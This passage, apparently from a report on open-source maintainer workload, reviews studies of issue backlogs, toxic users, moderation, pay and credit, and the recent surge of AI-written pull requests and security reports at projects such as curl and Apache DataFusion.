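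Requests don't arrive at a steady rate either. According to IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026), the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman has been handling many more bug reports lately because of AI.

Maintainers can limit their work by ignoring requests or closing them unsolved. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared the issue trackers of several coding tools. OpenCode, an AI coding agent, went from no open issues to nearly 4,000 in under a year, with 3,103 new ones in January 2026. Microsoft's code editor VS Code received 40,074 issues over the study period but never had more than about 4,900 open. In December 2025, its maintainers and their bots closed 5,951 issues in an end-of-year clean-up of stale reports.

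VS Code kept its backlog within that limit by closing issues aggressively, so we can't reliably tell which of two teams is overloaded by comparing their numbers of open issues. Some users also stop waiting and find an answer elsewhere, while others post again to ask for news, and it is hard to know which effect is larger. The model is most useful for showing why a modest rise in demand can overwhelm maintainers who had been keeping up. It can't predict how many issues will be open next year, and it doesn't account for how the maintainer feels about them.

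### How growth changes the work

Geiger, Howard and Irani interviewed 37 current and former maintainers and contributors in 2019 and 2020 for *The Labor of Maintaining and Scaling Free and Open-Source Software Projects* (2021). They focused on projects that volunteers had started and other organizations had come to rely on.

In a new project, the first request for help was welcome. It showed that someone was using the software, it might reveal a bug, and the person asking might become a co-maintainer. Maintainers of large projects described answering requests as an endless chore. One did it on weekday evenings and weekends, and said it took up a large part of their free time. In the model, C is fixed and extra work ends up in the backlog. In practice, a conscientious maintainer may work more hours instead, so the backlog can look stable while the maintainer loses free time.

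Unanswered issues take up no hours, but they can still wear maintainers down. GitHub displays the number of open issues prominently, and interviewees worried about how it made their projects look. Some felt obliged to acknowledge an issue within a day or two, even if they never fixed it, while others thought a week or more was fine. One traced burnout partly to notifications, which meant being "constantly reminded of the things that you're not doing". Clearing out stale reports may help with this, even without fixing any of the reported problems.

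Contributed code also created work for maintainers, who had to review it and then look after it indefinitely, while the contributor felt generous. Geiger and colleagues borrow a comparison with free puppies, which also need continuing care. Saying no was one of the more draining parts of the job, especially when the code was good but took the project in an unwanted direction. Several maintainers relied on automated tests to reduce this work, partly because contributors take criticism better from a computer. But someone has to write and update the tests, and running them can cause delays. In 2017 the Rust programming language ran over 126,000 tests on each proposed change, in 20 configurations that took two hours each, and contributors could wait days for the results.

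Geiger and colleagues use the term "scalar labor" for the work that enables a project to handle its own growth, such as recruiting, training, writing rules and raising money. If the number of users grows faster than this work gets done, the project builds up "scalar debt", overdue work that the maintainers have to catch up on when they have the least time. In the earlier example, suppose the maintainer spends five of the ten weekly hours training a helper for eight weeks. That adds 80 items to the backlog. If the helper then gives five hours a week and works equally fast, clearing those items takes another eight weeks. If the helper leaves sooner, the backlog is larger than it would have been without the training. Recruiting in a hurry is also risky. One overstretched maintainer gladly accepted a stranger's offer to help, and the stranger added code that secretly used people's computers to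 mine cryptocurrency.

The interviews can't show how common these experiences are, because the researchers chose people for variety. The interviewees also knew that foundations that fund open-source projects had paid for the study, which may have encouraged them to stress their need for support.

*Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (Linåker, Link and Lumbard, 2024), a smaller study, found much the same in projects with fewer people. It is based on interviews with ten maintainers from nine projects, most of which had only one or two maintainers. "Human infrastructure" here means the people, organizations and working arrangements that keep a project going. Talking to users often took priority over writing software. One maintainer said of a feature from a casual contributor, "that just means there is more code that I have to maintain".

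Maintainers felt pressure even when nobody wrote to them, because they felt responsible for the people who depended on their software. This feeling could grow with the number of users. Eghbal's distinction between using code and asking for attention is still useful, but it probably understates the strain that silent users put on a conscientious maintainer.

The study also complicates the usual advice to recruit more contributors. One maintainer made contributing easier and received many low-quality contributions as a result. In the model, a new contributor helps only if they take over more hours of work than they need in review and teaching. Linåker and colleagues therefore recommend documentation and training that improve contributions without taking much of the maintainers' time. They present the link between a project's popularity and its maintainers' workload as a proposition for others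 to test, which is appropriate for a study based on ten interviews.

### Academic maintainers in the R language

Many people who build research tools are academics who write software for their own work and then find that others rely on it. *University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* (Cai, O'Neil and Zacchiroli, 2025) studies this group in R, a statistics language that universities and companies both use. It draws on 2.3 million commits from 8,924 repositories and 285,395 issues from the 6,746 repositories that had any, and uses email addresses and user profiles to work out who employed the people involved.

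Researchers owned 31% of the repositories, and company employees owned 13%. Researchers also wrote 22% of the commits, compared with 6% for company employees, and were assigned 23% of the issues that had an assignee, compared with 14%. Cai and colleagues conclude that researchers support industry users without pay.

The evidence that academics maintain much of R is strong, but the evidence about who helps whom is weaker, because the totals for each group don't show how often a researcher answered a company employee. Researchers received 24% of the assigned issues labelled as questions, barely more than their share of all assigned issues. Among people who closed issues, company employees closed an average of 23 each and researchers 15. About half of the repository owners used addresses that didn't show their employer, and some of these owners were certainly academics. A university address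 also doesn't show whether maintaining the package is part of someone's paid job.

Cai and colleagues also examined how well users describe their problems. Of 1,431 issues with "bug" in the title, 30% did not carry a bug label. The researchers treat these as mistaken reports that waste maintainers' time, but some may have been real bugs that nobody labelled. A clearer result is that 95% of the issues with a bug label did not have "bug" in the title, so a maintainer looking for bugs has to open and read the issues.

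The researchers also read 23 discussions about finding new maintainers. In one, a maintainer asked for help because they had too many packages to look after. Another could answer questions but had no time to write code. Because the researchers chose discussions on this topic, the examples illustrate overwork but don't show how widespread it is.

R packages are a reasonable comparison for research tools like TransformerLens, but the ones in the study came from R's official archive and tend to be older and more stable. A library that has to support each new family of language models probably needs more upkeep for the same number of users.

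### Why support work earns so little credit

Universities reward publications and citations, and an answer in an issue thread counts as neither. Cai and colleagues write that academics usually create something, collect citations and move on, but people keep asking questions about software. A paper describing a package can earn citations, but its authors get the same credit whether they answer five questions a year or five hundred. A postdoc who spends Fridays helping users has less to show a hiring committee than one who spends them on another paper.

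When one R package changed hands, the old and new maintainers negotiated over credit. The previous maintainer wanted to stay listed as an author of the package and did not ask for authorship on any papers, but said an acknowledgement or citation would be welcome. This arrangement credits people for writing the code but has no obvious place for someone who only answers users. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) argues more broadly that much of the labour behind software is undocumented and unattributed to particular people. An employer or funder who wanted to reward this work would have trouble finding out who did it.

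The personal rewards also come early. In the interview with Chokshi, Eghbal points out that a developer gains a reputation by creating something popular, but once everyone knows who created it, further maintenance adds little. The upkeep continues and may even grow. Maintainers can learn from providing support, as the people Geiger and colleagues interviewed said of small projects, but answering the same installation question many times probably teaches them nothing new.

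Grants often make this imbalance worse. Maintainers told Geiger and colleagues that funders tend to pay for new features and not for repairs, security or compatibility. An academic can win money to add features to a tool, which gives users more to ask about, but have none for answering them.

### Whether pay solves overload

In the model, paying the maintainer works if the money buys enough hours. Suppose a grant lets the maintainer in the example spend 25 hours a week on requests instead of 10. The load falls from 2 to 0.8, and once the old backlog is gone, new requests take a tenth of a week on average. But if users see that the project now has a paid maintainer and send 20% more requests, the average rises to half a week. If they send 25% more, the maintainer has no slack left and the backlog starts growing again.

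These studies didn't measure whether pay increases requests, but Linåker and colleagues report that it can change expectations. Organizations have come to expect important infrastructure projects to have paid maintainers, and paid maintainers still worked in their personal time because their communities expected it. One maintainer described colleagues who wanted to earn money from open source without working too many hours a day. This is evidence that pay doesn't automatically limit the work, but it doesn't show that paid maintainers are worse off than unpaid ones. Most interviewees wanted to be paid, and many dreamed of working full-time on their project.

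The form of payment also matters. One maintainer received about $100 a month in donations and called it pocket money, which is too little to replace any hours of other work. Another said that a regular job reduced stress because it came with benefits, which can help even if the queue of requests stays the same length. Income from customers can instead add stress. One maintainer was happy to let customers pay to have planned features built sooner, but another warned that when paying customers want a lot, it is hard to find time for everyone else's questions.

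Raising and spending money takes time too. Maintainers of projects with several full-time employees told Geiger and colleagues that they did less and less work on the software and more on fundraising and management. One academic who had hired people with grants felt obliged to keep winning grants so that those employees could keep their jobs. Another project collected company donations easily but had no system for deciding who should get the money.

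Some projects with enough money hire people to answer bug reports and fix problems, which Geiger and colleagues say can relieve major burdens. This is probably the best use of money for an overloaded project, because it adds hours for handling the backlog. It also fits Tidelift's finding that more maintainers wanted help from another experienced maintainer than wanted more income. A raise for a maintainer who already works full-time on a project adds no hours, though it may be fair and may persuade that person to stay.

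## Entitled and abusive users

When a project falls behind, some users take out their frustration on the maintainer. Researchers use the word "toxicity" for insulting, hostile or demeaning messages in a project's discussions. They usually include entitlement, which means demanding free work as if the maintainer owed it, even when the message contains no swearing.

### How a request turns hostile

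Suppose a bug in a library stops a user's work. The user reports it and considers it urgent, but to the maintainer it is one of forty requests that week and may affect hardly anyone else. A week later the maintainer still hasn't got to it. The user doesn't know what else the maintainer is dealing with, takes the silence as a refusal, and writes again, this time to complain about the maintainer.

Parts of this sequence show up in real discussions. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (Imran and Sarker, 2025) examined 81 toxic threads (issues or pull requests with their replies) about bugs. In 17 of them, a user thought the bug was critical while the maintainers dismissed it or were slow to deal with it. One user wrote, "my whole project is on hold now". *Did You Miss My Comment or What?* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) takes its title from a user who opened a new issue to complain about the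 wait on another. In fewer than half of its threads about trouble with the software (12 of 29), the hostility began only after the maintainers had failed to reply at once or to solve the problem.

A maintainer's response can also make things worse. Maintainers often need more details to reproduce a bug, but a frustrated user may see the request as another obstacle. One user refused to fill in a project's standard form because "it's more to help you then me". Closing old issues in bulk keeps the backlog small, but a maintainer told Hsieh and colleagues that doing it automatically was "insanely user hostile".

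In 2016 a user reported a fault in AngularJS, a framework for building web applications, and complained of "waiting 2 years for Angular" to get the feature right. One of the project's developers asked what kind of attitude that was and added, "you had 2 years to provide a PR" (a pull request). *Stress and Burnout in Open Source* (Raman, Cao and colleagues, 2020) uses this exchange as its example of an entitled message. The user's report also included steps to reproduce the fault, and the project labelled it a bug. The developers couldn't ignore the message without losing a real bug report, so someone had to read past the complaint and decide whether to answer it in public.

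Trying to help such a user sometimes works and sometimes makes the user more abusive. In 58 of the 100 toxic issues that Miller and colleagues studied, maintainers or others tried to discuss the problem. The discussion turned constructive in 32 of those cases and led to more toxicity in 19. The researchers didn't measure how long this took, but they note that many replies were patient and written for the particular case.

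### What toxic comments contain and who writes them

Toxic threads are too rare to find by reading issues at random, so both teams searched for them. Miller and colleagues collected issues flagged by an automatic detector, issues that mentioned a code of conduct, issues locked as "too heated" and deleted issues. They read the candidates and took up to 20 toxic issues from each group, with no more than two from any one project. Imran and Sarker ran two detectors over 8,723 bug threads from 100 popular projects. They read the 203 most suspicious threads and judged 81 of them toxic.

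| Form | Among 100 toxic issues | Among 81 toxic bug threads | Bug threads where it drew a toxic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 55 | 18 | 9 |
| Entitlement | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| Unprofessional language | 23 | 17 | 0 |
| Arrogance | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Trolling | 17 | Not a category | Not a category |
| Vulgarity | Recorded separately, in about half | 19 | 3 |

In the bug threads, vulgarity, insults, unprofessional language and entitlement together made up about 80% of the sample, though a comment could count under several headings. Entitlement drew a toxic reply in 9 of 14 threads and vulgarity in only 3 of 19, so people may find being ordered about more provoking than being sworn at, but there were too few threads to be sure.

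The categories also include some mild remarks. In one example of unprofessional language, a person says "Darn it" after failing to reproduce a bug, and one example of entitlement calls a decision "a disappointing outcome". Either remark seems unlikely to drive a maintainer away, so a count of toxic threads includes some that probably hurt nobody.

Most of the hostility comes from outside the project. An outsider wrote the first toxic comment in 56 of the 81 bug threads, and the person who had reported the bug wrote toxic comments in 41. In the sample of 100, the largest group of toxic commenters (39) had opened issues before but had no public code on GitHub. Another 16 were experienced developers who had never contributed to the project. Only 13 were new accounts, so anonymous trolls are a small part of the problem. Miller and colleagues found no entitled comments in small, little-used projects,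 possibly because users expect less of them.

Project members wrote 19 of the 100 toxic comments, usually in response to a demand or complaint. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) looked at the 16 people who each appeared in at least ten toxic threads. Fifteen had permission to change a project's code, and all fifteen had written toxic comments and tried to moderate other people's. One asked a user, "Have you ever written a parser of anything in your life?" These people were very active, so they had more chances than most to be in a toxic thread.

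### How common toxicity is

The 100 issues and 81 threads can't show how common toxicity is, because the researchers chose them for being toxic. The same is true of the 404 locked threads in *Incivility in Open Source Projects* (2024), where the most common forms of incivility were bitter frustration, impatience and mocking. Locking is also a poor indicator of toxicity. When Miller and colleagues read 165 issues that maintainers had locked as "too heated", they judged only 40 toxic.

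Raman and colleagues made an early attempt to count toxic issue comments by building a detector for them. They trained it on hand-labelled comments from heated threads that had been locked and from threads where a maintainer had complained about someone's "attitude". The detector combined a politeness score with a general toxicity score from Google. They also adjusted it for words like "kill", which programmers use for stopping a program.

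The detector flagged about 6 in every 1,000 of the 1.7 million issues it was run on, which dated from 2012 to 2018. But in a test on labelled examples, it found only 35% of the toxic comments, and when the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen issues that it had flagged, half were not toxic. Because false alarms raise the estimate and missed cases lower it, the true rate could be higher or lower than 6 in 1,000.

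The best recent estimate is similar, at 0.76%. Rahman and colleagues collected 124,757 conversations from 340 popular projects, covering January 2024 to January 2025. A small language model labelled each one, a second program picked out the 1,874 labels most likely to be wrong, and two of the researchers checked those by hand. They counted 946 toxic conversations in total. They also checked 5,000 of the remaining conversations and found 11 errors.

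The result still depends on what counts as toxic. In this sample, 0.23% of the accepted pull requests were toxic, while Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier automated count by Sarker and others that put the share at 2.47%. The projects also differed, but a tenfold gap is a good reason not to compare percentages from different detectors.

In a 2024 GitHub survey that Rahman and colleagues cite, 64% of developers had experienced or witnessed a negative interaction. This is consistent with a toxicity rate below 1% of conversations. Someone who read 135 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one toxic one (1 − 0.9924^135 ≈ 0.64), and many developers read far more than that.

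### How much a rare attack can hurt

If 0.76% of requests turned toxic, a maintainer who gets 40 requests a week would face about 16 toxic conversations a year. Even if each took ten times as long as an ordinary request, they would add only about 7% to the year's work. That could matter to someone who is barely keeping up, but doubling the number of users would add much more. If toxicity wears maintainers down, it is probably mainly because of how it makes them feel.

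The evidence for that comes from maintainers' own accounts, and it is hard to say how typical they are. Miller and colleagues decided not to contact the people in the threads they studied, because asking about the abuse might cause more distress. As a result, they could not judge how much harm the comments had done.

Some of what maintainers find draining isn't toxic. In a 2017 blog post, the maintainer Nolan Lawson called GitHub notifications "a constant stream of negativity" because nobody opens an issue when they are satisfied. A stream of polite bug reports would fit that description, though a toxicity detector should flag none of them.

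The harm also depends on how many people share it. Rahman and colleagues identified 21 projects with few new issues but a high share of toxic ones. Typically, only one person with permission to change the code took part in these projects' toxic discussions, compared with 23 in busy projects with a low share. They take this as a sign that well-organized teams have less toxicity. That may be right, but a quiet project needs only a few toxic threads to reach a high percentage, and a busy project has more maintainers who could appear in any thread. More worryingly, a lone maintainer may have nobody to hand an abusive user over to.

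### Whether toxicity makes maintainers quit

None of these studies shows that toxicity causes maintainers to quit, though the definition of toxicity can make it seem as if they do. Miller and colleagues use a common definition, in which a toxic comment is "likely to make someone leave a discussion", but a comment can meet that definition even if nobody leaves.

*The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon* (2021), a study of code reviews, found that the targets of uncivil comments most often stopped taking part in the discussion. Some replied civilly, and a few escalated. Someone who drops out of a discussion may still keep working on the project.

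The claim that toxicity causes burnout and departures often spreads through citations. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (Sarker, Turzo and Bosu, 2025) lists the departure of long-term contributors among the consequences of antisocial behaviour, citing non-academic sources such as Lawson's post. For stress and burnout, it cites Raman and colleagues, who measured neither. The paper itself studies which projects, pull requests and people attract toxicity.

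The reasons people give when they quit are better evidence. Miller and colleagues describe four senior members of the Perl programming language community who stepped down over problems in the community. One was elected in 2016 aiming to rid a mailing list of abuse, and when he left in 2021 he blamed "continuous bullying and hostility". Hostility was also the most common reason given in the public farewells that Gray collected. These accounts make it likely that hostility drives some people out, but they don't cover people who put up with similar abuse and stayed.

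To estimate the effect of attacks, researchers would have to follow maintainers over time and compare those who were attacked with similar ones who weren't. They would need to account for project popularity, which Sarker and colleagues found is associated with more toxicity, because popularity also brings more work. A maintainer of a popular project might quit because of the work rather than the toxicity.

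Burnout could also lead to abuse, since an exhausted maintainer may answer late or curtly, which makes users angrier. Projects that resolved more of their issues had less toxicity, but this could be because slow maintainers provoke hostility or because hostility slows maintainers down. Attacks by trolls who target many projects might help test whether abuse causes burnout, since they depend less on the maintainer's behavior.

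The same problem affects the claim that toxicity keeps bugs from being fixed. Imran and Sarker found that the reported bug or request was resolved in 36 of their 81 toxic threads. In 24 threads, more toxic comments followed the first, and only 6 of these were resolved, compared with 30 of the other 57. But an unfixed bug also gives people a reason to keep complaining. Of the 79 toxic issues, 23 (29%) had a linked pull request, while two earlier studies of other projects had found 36% and 40%. A fairer comparison would have been with the 122 threads that Imran and Sarker judged not to be toxic, but they didn't report how many of those were resolved or had linked pull requests.

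### Moderation, codes of conduct and bots

GitHub lets maintainers close or lock a discussion, hide or delete comments, and block users. Many projects also have a code of conduct that sets out how participants should behave. Hsieh and colleagues interviewed 14 maintainers and moderators from ten projects about how they use these tools, and sorted the interviewees' practices into four strategies.

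Punishment includes deleting comments, locking threads and banning people. Mediation means talking to both sides of a dispute, which moderators did mostly when project members were in conflict with each other. Prevention includes early warnings, codes of conduct and forms that tell users what to include in a report. The fourth strategy, reform, means politely explaining why a comment was inappropriate. One moderator considered this the most effective response but didn't always have the energy for it, and admitted to sometimes responding with hostility.

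The same moderator thought the main harm of an entitled comment was that other users would see it and think such behaviour was acceptable. On this view, a public reply is partly for those users, and is worth writing even if the offender never improves or leaves for good.

Locking a thread or citing the code of conduct usually ends the immediate argument. In the threads that Miller and colleagues read, people reminded of the code mostly stopped replying, and few opened a new issue after a lock. Exceptions included a user who insisted on keeping the same tone and got banned. Whether people behave better afterwards is unknown. Enforcement also seems uncommon in ordinary bug threads, since Imran and Sarker saw maintainers enforce a code of conduct in only 3 of 81.

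Moderation takes work, and small projects may have nobody to spare for it. Six of the ten projects in the interviews had designated moderators. One of the largest had a team of eight to ten, with a private repository where several hundred collaborators could report problems. A moderation team can shield the maintainers from abuse, but its members still have to read it. One moderator on the large project's team took regular breaks from the job "cause I burn out".

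Bots could read some of the comments instead. One called Sentiment Bot replies to comments that seem toxic and links to the code of conduct. It once responded to a project's founder who had called an old feature rubbish. Another bot flagged the word "master", the name of the main copy of the code in software the project relied on. Someone has to check each false alarm, and moderators said bots also miss passive aggression and conflicts that began on another platform. Some moderators still thought a bot could usefully give the first warning to a user shouting in capital letters, partly because a warning from a machine feels less personal.

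Hsieh and colleagues first approached projects that used moderation bots, but most of those owners had little experience of moderating, so the researchers turned to projects with moderation teams or written guidelines. Their interviews therefore describe projects that take moderation seriously. They interviewed only people who moderate, and they didn't measure whether any strategy reduced toxicity or kept maintainers from leaving.

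None of these strategies is designed for users who only pretend to be frustrated, like the accounts that pressed the maintainer of xz, a compression tool, to accept help. The researchers also give no separate figures for the tone of discussion in alignment research tools.

### Making thanks easier

Moderation reduces the hostile messages a maintainer sees, but it doesn't bring in friendly ones. In *Hug Reports*, Khadpe, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to make it easier for users to say thank you. They argue that thanks are rare partly because programmers use a library in their code editor, where nothing reminds them of the people who wrote it. To thank those people, a user has to go to GitHub, work out who they are and find a way to reach them. The obvious way is an issue tracker, which is meant for problems. Users who want a bug fixed will make that effort, but satisfied users have no such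 incentive.

The researchers built an extension for a popular code editor that put a button next to each line using an outside library. Users could click it to send thanks for the whole library or just the part used on that line, with an optional personal note. Eighteen people used the extension for three weeks. The researchers then looked up the 20 most recent contributors to each piece of code and sent each person one email with all their thanks, to avoid adding to their notifications. The emails went to 550 contributors, 26 of whom took part in the follow-up research.

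Users and contributors found the thank-you exchanges meaningful. Contributors' reactions depended on how much they felt they had contributed to the work they were thanked for. Some people took a thank-you as a sign that the code was useful, and others took it as a personal message.

This small trial of a design can't show that thanks prevent burnout or keep anyone in a project. The users were aged 23 to 30, and many were recruited around one American university. The researchers encouraged users to send thanks at least twice on each day they wrote code. Fewer than 5% of the contributors took part in the follow-up, and those who disliked the email were probably less likely to reply. The researchers chose recipients from the record of code changes, so a maintainer who had spent the year answering questions might have received nothing.

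Thanking maintainers might still help, since appreciation is plausibly one of the resources that protect people from burnout. Researchers could test this by sending thanks to a random half of a large group of maintainers, then comparing the two halves' scores on a burnout questionnaire and how many in each half were still active a year later.

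## Contributions written by AI

Contributions written with AI are usually polite, but they still take up maintainers' time. Maintainers call the worst of them "AI slop", meaning low-quality contributions that people send with little checking. Several large projects have struggled with slop since 2025. The experience of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, suggests that good AI contributions can overload maintainers too.

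### How contributing became cheap

Before AI coding tools, someone who wanted to fix a bug in another person's project had to reproduce the fault, find its cause in unfamiliar code, write the fix and explain it. That could take an evening or a week, so people who didn't care much about the project tended not to bother. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* argues that this effort filtered for people who had engaged with the project, though it never guaranteed quality. The effort also kept out people who might have had good ideas, so many projects worked to reduce it.

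An AI agent can now do all of these steps from a short prompt, then write the description and open the pull request. The maintainer still has to work out what problem the change addresses, whether anybody has that problem, and whether the fix deals with the cause. This has become harder in one respect, because a careful explanation with tests used to be decent evidence that the author understood the change, and now it is hardly evidence at all.

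Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, software for running database queries. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) writes that review comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. Lamb learns little from these exchanges and doubts that the contributors learn more. Maintainers used to review newcomers' code partly to train future colleagues, but that only works if the newcomers read the reviews.

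One account opened 12 pull requests to DataFusion in under three hours. If each takes half an hour to review, a maintainer needs six hours for all 12, while the person behind the account may have spent only a few minutes. In the load model, AI increases the number of arrivals and perhaps the time each one takes, but maintainers have the same hours as before.

### What maintainers told the Linux Foundation

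The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), by Sam Boysel and Anni Lai, is based on a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about 25% of incoming pull requests were AI slop. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%.

According to *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026), the 25% figure comes from estimates by 111 respondents, not a count of pull requests. The foundation's web page for the report omits this and presents "1 in 4" as a finding about pull requests themselves. Even if every estimate were correct, averaging them would probably give a project with five pull requests a month the same weight as one with five hundred, so the result wouldn't be the share of slop across open source.

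It is also unclear exactly what people were estimating. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, by Carter, the foundation's head of research, describes these submissions as both low-quality and AI-generated. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes them as either low-quality or AI-generated, which would include good code written with AI.

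The foundation recruited respondents through its newsletters and social media and through partners, including Red Hat, which sponsored the report. The Linux Foundation's invitation offered a discount on training courses to anyone who finished the survey. People with a grievance about AI contributions and people who like AI tools may both have been keener than others to take part.

The answers about workload are probably more reliable, because maintainers only had to say whether it had gone up or down. According to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of maintainers said contributions had increased. In large projects, 69% said so, and 64% said reviews now took longer. Carter says reviewers on these projects increasingly get submissions that look clean at first but lack proper testing or don't fit the project's design.

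Burnout was the top concern in large projects, where 63% of maintainers chose it and 60% chose the quality of contributions. In smaller projects, code quality came first. The gap between 63% and 60% is about three people at most, if no more people answered this question than estimated the amount of slop. Maintainers can worry about burnout without being burned out, so the 63% doesn't measure how many have burned out.

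### Pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) counted cases instead of asking for estimates. They searched the titles and labels of pull requests in 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam". This works because annoyed maintainers often rename or label pull requests. After removing 173 false matches by hand, the researchers had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

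The first case dated from July 2024, and for about a year there were no more than five a month. There were 50 in October 2025 and 62 in January 2026. The monthly number peaked at 342 in May 2026 and then stayed almost level, with 335 in July, the last month of the study. More projects, 14, had their first case in May 2026 than in any other month.

The researchers acknowledge that some of this growth may come from the popularity of the word "slop", which a maintainer closing a bad AI-written pull request in 2024 had no reason to use. The timing also fits the spread of coding agents that can open pull requests by themselves, but the study can't separate the two explanations.

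Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests, or 0.6%. A study from before AI coding tools found that projects merged about 85% of pull requests. This comparison is close to circular, since a maintainer who wants to merge a pull request has little reason to call it slop. The 0.6% therefore doesn't measure how often projects accept AI-written code. Maintainers also flag work based on their own judgement, and inexperienced people may have written some of it without AI.

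Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours. The median number of comments was one, and the median size was 37 changed lines, which is smaller than one might expect. An obviously bad pull request may take a maintainer only a minute or two. If so, the ones that take the most time are those that look plausible enough to need a proper review, and many of those probably never get the label.

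The researchers read the discussions to find out why maintainers had flagged or closed each one. These were the most common entries, and a pull request could have several reasons:

| Reason maintainers gave | All 76 projects | Without the two most affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
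| Changes had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 | 48 |

Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, about a quarter of the total, so Raskin and colleagues probably overstate it when they write that this happened in "most" cases. They suggest that the silence may be a sign of fatigue, though they allow that some projects may have a policy of not replying. A policy seems more likely, since 339 of the 439 cases came from just two projects.

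Transformers, Hugging Face's library of AI models, had 454 flagged pull requests, and click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Together the two projects make up about 42% of the data. Half of the 76 projects had fewer than five cases each.

Fewer than 1% of the 10,000 projects had any. The Linux Foundation's 25% measures something different, and the search finds only projects that use particular words, so the two figures may not conflict as they seem to. For example, the search would have missed the label "Prolific Author", which DataFusion's maintainers use.

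### Apache DataFusion

Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the number of open pull requests in DataFusion rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. Lamb infers from the pace that most of the new work came from short prompts with little human checking. Some accounts had submitted over 500 pull requests across GitHub.

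Long-standing contributors paid part of the cost. Lamb used to give newcomers priority, but so many arrived that regular contributors often waited weeks for a review, and larger projects moved more slowly than Lamb wanted. (Lamb also blames a personal habit of starting too many things at once.)

The maintainers made four main changes:

- Contributors without write access may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts.
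- The AI policy asks agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close those without it more quickly.
- Maintainers close pull requests from prolific authors who ignore review comments or paste in an agent's replies.
- Automated tests run on the contributor's own GitHub allowance instead of the shared one.

The last change had a clear effect. Before it, tests had taken more than seven hours to start on some days, and afterwards they took minutes to run. The effect of the other changes is harder to judge. On 1 December, Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing. It might have climbed faster without the limits, but there is no comparison project.

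Lamb now also asks for changes much more often. One proposal shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 before the maintainers merged it. These requests improve the code, but each round of comments takes more of the reviewer's time.

Lamb called the experience "deeply demotivating" and reported enjoying reviews less than before. That resembles the loss of interest that burnout questionnaires measure, but Lamb also reported not being ready to quit, and two blog posts are not enough to diagnose burnout.

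### When the reports got better

curl's trouble began with security reports. In 2025 the project received three or four a week, and most did not describe real security problems, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Daniel Stenberg leads the project. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team, for anything from 30 minutes to three hours each, as Stenberg wrote while curl still paid rewards for valid reports. That comes to somewhere between 5 and 48 hours of work a week.

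Many of the bug reports sent to cURL were invented by AI and described functions that did not exist or crashes that never happened. The project closed its bug bounty, which rewarded people for reporting bugs, on 1 February 2026. By then, fewer than one in twenty reports was valid, according to the page for Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*.

By April, Stenberg said that curl had stopped getting slop and was receiving more and more "really good security reports", nearly all made with AI. Ending the rewards may have helped by removing the reason to gamble on a false report. But better AI models probably helped more, since the number of reports rose after the rewards ended. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described the same change.

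The improvement did not reduce the work. Stenberg wrote in a May post, quoted by Willison (2026), that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and that his wife had expressed concern about his hours. On some days in October, about ten new reports arrived. Even if each report took three people only half an hour, a week at that rate would take 105 person-hours, or 15 hours for each member of the team. In his slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg notes that better reports take longer to assess.

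Maintainers who delete slop still have a responsibility to deal with accurate reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would betray curl's users. Some of curl's maintainers also have paid support contracts to honour.

A report can identify a real bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how, in November, a scanning service that curl had asked to join, run by the AI company Anthropic, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, many with suggested fixes. By Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 14 November 2026, the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged almost all the others to be ordinary bugs. Fixing both kinds benefits users, but the team had to work out which were which.

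In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says all the key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". On 26 October the project began moving less serious reports to its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg's account is good evidence of overload and strain, though it doesn't measure burnout. It also suggests that projects can't count on better AI to relieve their maintainers.

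Pull requests to curl have not improved as much. Their number rose steeply in the autumn, and they were uneven in quality and came with long AI-written explanations, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026. They may have improved less because an agent can test whether a crash is real but can't easily test whether a project wants a change.

### Using AI to review

Maintainers use AI as well. According to Zorz, about three in four of those in the Linux Foundation survey use it to vet contributions, usually to summarize a change or look for errors in its logic. curl has added AI code analysers and review bots.

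Respondents who use AI estimated that it cuts the time they spend writing code by 52% and reviewing it by more than 40%. If both figures are right, taking 40% for reviews, and everyone works the same hours, contributors could produce about 2.1 times as much code and reviewers could check about 1.7 times as much, so the reviewers' load would still rise by about a quarter. The real increase could be larger, because AI also brings in new contributors, or smaller, because many contributors will use the saved time for something else.

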